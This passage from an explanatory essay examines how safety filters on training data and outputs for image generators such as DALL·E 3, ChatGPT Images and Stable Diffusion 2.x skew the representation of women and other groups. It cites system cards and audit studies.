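For DALL·E 3, released in October 2023, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the kinds it considered most important, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. In the system card, OpenAI justified the change by saying that it enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women. A looser filter restores harmless pictures to the dataset, which reweighting doesn't do. But OpenAI published no keep rates or caption counts for the new filters, so their effect can't be compared with that of the old ones.

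DALL·E 3, by contrast, tended by default to generate images of people who looked white, female and young. OpenAI saw the same tendency in images from its early testers, although those also depend on what the testers asked for. The company did not attribute this tendency to the looser filters, and it reported no comparison with a version trained on more strictly filtered data. It also described DALL·E 3's biases as "resembling those in DALL·E 2", which is odd if DALL·E 2's main problem was too few women. OpenAI may have been thinking mostly of race and age, or DALL·E 2 may have generated plenty of women for everyday requests and few for jobs such as chief executive.

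Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced unrequested suggestive pictures of both sexes, most noticeably of women. Prompts that could trigger this included "two men chasing a woman as she runs away" and a description of someone enjoying a picnic in a park. The looser filter on DALL·E 3's training data could plausibly have contributed, because it admitted more suggestive photographs, but OpenAI did not make that connection. To reduce the problem, OpenAI ran a classifier on each finished picture. If the classifier flagged one, the system generated the picture again while steering away from whatever had triggered the flag. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7% in the released version. OpenAI did not give the rate before the fix.

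Checking finished images can reintroduce the old filter's bias at a later stage. OpenAI built its new classifier on CLIP, as LAION had done, and cleaned the training labels with a Microsoft service that scores how racy an image is. The final version still flagged 10.4% of the harmless images in one of OpenAI's test sets. The company did not break this down by gender, even though all three classifiers that Leu and colleagues audited wrongly flagged images of women more often than images of men. An error at this stage is less serious, however, because it spoils or alters one image, while an error in a data filter removes an example the model could have learned from.

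OpenAI dealt with DALL·E 3's tendency to show young, white women by changing prompts. People used DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT, which already expanded short requests into detailed ones, and OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to describe a wider range of people. On an internal test of how well the rewritten prompts met OpenAI's guidelines, the tuning raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. A second rewriting step would have raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI launched without one to keep the system simpler and faster. Early in development, rewriting sometimes went too far, adding people to scenes or giving human traits to nonhuman things.

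### Gender in OpenAI's newer image models

In its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published that April, OpenAI no longer discussed filtering training data or reported measurements of gender or race. The card describes checks on the user's prompt, any uploaded images and the finished picture. In a test of 3,112 images made from prompts designed to break the rules, 685 images broke them, and the checks caught 658 of those. OpenAI gave no figure for how many harmless pictures the checks blocked. The company may well still filter its training data, but the card doesn't show whether it does.

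Outside researchers who measured the results mostly found more men than women. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, used OpenAI's GPT Image 1 to make one picture for each of 75 jobs, and 66.7% of the pictures showed men. For 25 jobs not strongly associated with either sex, 22 of the 25 pictures (88%) showed men, although men hold about half of such jobs in the United States. Contreras works for the company that makes the testing tool.

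A larger test avoided jobs altogether. In January 2026, Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 1,600 pictures with GPT Image 1.5 from four descriptions of an unspecified person. A face-analysis program classified 70.6% of the people as men. The wording made an enormous difference:

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5, men | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, men |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
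| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Google's Gemini model drew women almost every time, so training on web images doesn't have to produce a lean towards men. The effect of the wording is another reason not to judge OpenAI's filter by a single prompt such as "a ceo".

In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026), Entezami, Lan and Endres asked GPT Image 2 for pictures to illustrate programming courses. The name suggests this is the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, though the paper doesn't confirm it. Of the 134 pictures that showed one person, 125 showed a man. All nine women appeared in pictures about designing user interfaces. Pictures of groups were close to balanced, with 240 men and 212 women. OpenAI had said it deliberately made DALL·E 3 depict groups more diversely when the prompt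 didn't specify their makeup, and a similar policy could explain the difference here.

None of these tests can isolate the effect of a data filter. That would require comparing two models trained with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, as OpenAI did with GLIDE. OpenAI has not published another such comparison since.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had a more obvious problem with its filter in late 2022. For version 2.0, it used LAION's NSFW classifier to remove adult content from the training data. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filtered data improved pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users found it harder to get good pictures of people.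 Within a few weeks, the company loosened the filter to reduce false positives and trained version 2.0 further on the enlarged dataset. It released the result as version 2.1 and reported better anatomy and hands.

OpenAI and Stability AI both loosened a filter that had removed too many harmless pictures. Stability AI's users complained because the damage was visible in single images. A shortage of women is harder to notice, since each picture of a male executive can look fine on its own.

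The filter probably removed more pictures of women than of men, because LAION's classifier made far more errors on women, but neither Stability AI nor anyone else has published a count. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared several versions of Stable Diffusion by generating 2,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with each. Men appeared in 77.0% of the pictures from version 1.5, which came before the new filter, and in 77.3% of those from version 2.1. The researchers did not test version 2.0, where the filter was strictest. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 also differ in their training data and in the component that interprets prompts, and these differences could have cancelled out an effect of the filter.

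### Filters that are not looking for sexual images

A filter can skew a dataset even if it doesn't screen for sexual content. Many developers of image datasets use CLIP to discard pictures that don't seem to match their captions. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) audited this method on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public project for comparing ways of building such datasets. An NSFW filter had already removed some images. The researchers then followed the usual practice of keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores.

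Amazon's face-analysis software estimated the gender of the person in each of about 11,000 pictures with a single face. There were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before CLIP-filtering and 63.9% more afterward. So women's share fell from about 41% to 38%, and a picture of a woman was about 87% as likely to be kept as a picture of a man. The same calculation for OpenAI's caption counts gives 91% (0.86/0.94). The quality filter therefore reduced pictures of women relative to pictures of men somewhat more than OpenAI's filters did, but it also removed 70% of the data instead of 5%.

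A second method of estimating gender, based on CLIP's own features, gave a smaller gap. The filter kept 608 of 2,444 pictures of women (25%) and 847 of 3,070 pictures of men (28%). Other differences were less regular:

- Among young people, the filter favoured girls over boys. Among people over 20, it favoured men, and it was especially likely to remove older women.
- It kept 35% of the pictures of Black men and 29% of those of Black women.
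- It removed captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" much more often than captions that mentioned other identities.

Hong and colleagues point out that the filter may not be the only cause. For example, some groups may appear more often on websites with poorly written captions. The researchers also found that the earlier NSFW filter had missed large numbers of images from pornographic websites, and that the later filter had missed them too.

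The list of identity words came from a 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues of C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. C4's makers had removed pages containing words on a blocklist. Hong and colleagues report that the blocklist removed mentions of marginalized groups more often than others, and that words for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people were among the worst affected. A blocklist works on single words, so it can't distinguish pornography from a health guide or news report that uses the same word.

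More elaborate text filters have other biases. Gururangan and colleagues, cited by Hong and colleagues, found that the filter used to select high-quality text for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was more likely to select writing from larger schools and from schools in wealthier and more urban areas. Lucy and colleagues later found that several filters for quality and for English removed web pages at different rates depending on their topic and where their authors lived.

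Developers can also try to remove sexual content after training, by adjusting the model so that it no longer produces such images. This is called machine unlearning, and it avoids retraining the model on filtered data. In *Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning* (2024), Wei and colleagues found that some unlearning methods amplified biases the model already had. This might happen if a model associates nudity with women, because making it less likely to draw nudity would then also make it less likely to draw women. Only some of the methods had this effect, so it is probably avoidable.

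### Whether filtering is worth the cost

*No Safe Dose* provides the best measurement of what a filter achieves. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their image generator without the 1.2% of images labelled unsafe, the share of unsafe pictures it produced fell from 20.6% to 16.6%. They repeated the training with different random starting points and got similar averages, 21.8% and 17.7%, so the benefit is real, but most of the unsafe output remained. The model could apparently combine things it had learned from safe pictures into unsafe scenes.

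The whole benefit came from the prompts meant to elicit unsafe pictures. With the 1,000 harmless prompts, the rate was about 1% with or without filtering, which is within the classifier's normal error. OpenAI had filtered DALL·E 2's data partly to prevent explicit pictures from appearing by accident. There was no sign of that benefit in this experiment, although 1,000 prompts are too few to reveal a small one. OpenAI found the skew with this same kind of harmless prompt. If both results hold generally, people who ask for ordinary pictures get skewed results from a filter that helps only when someone asks for an explicit picture. The filter can still protect other people, such as a woman whom somebody wants to depict naked.

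Friedrich and colleagues next tried a stricter filter, which removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged. It removed another 1.15 million images, compared with 96,000 the first time, and about 93% of these had been flagged by only one of the three additional classifiers. Unsafe output fell by less than it had with the first filter, dropping a further three points to 13.6%, and the results for fully filtered data varied by about that much between training runs. Some kinds of image also affected output much more than others. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original data but accounted for only 0.8 points of the difference in output, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8. These results support OpenAI's later choice of narrow filters for the most important categories over the broad filters it used for DALL·E 2.

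Friedrich and colleagues also concluded that filtering had no measurable cost in quality. They generated 30,000 pictures from the captions of ordinary photographs and scored them in three standard ways, none of which would be likely to reveal a gender shift:

- CLIPScore measures how well a picture fits its caption. A man and a woman fit "a doctor" equally well.
- ImageReward predicts how much people would like a picture. It also judges one picture at a time, so it can't register that 95 out of 100 doctors are men.
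- Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the generated pictures as a group with a group of real ones. A gender shift could change this score slightly, but so could a change in lighting or background. If the real photographs showed more men than women, a shift towards men could even improve it.

The researchers also calculated FID against each model's own training images, and filtering did not change the score. But if a filter removes many of the women from a dataset, a model trained on it gets a good score on this test by generating few images of women.

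The paper contains no measurements of gender or any other demographic trait. However, Friedrich and colleagues have released the models and the generated pictures to researchers, who could count the women and men in the output of the filtered and unfiltered versions. The counts would apply mainly to models trained on synthetic images, which may not sexualise women as much as web photographs do. Friedrich and colleagues also trained one model on about 1.5 million filtered web photographs, but they did not train an unfiltered version for comparison.
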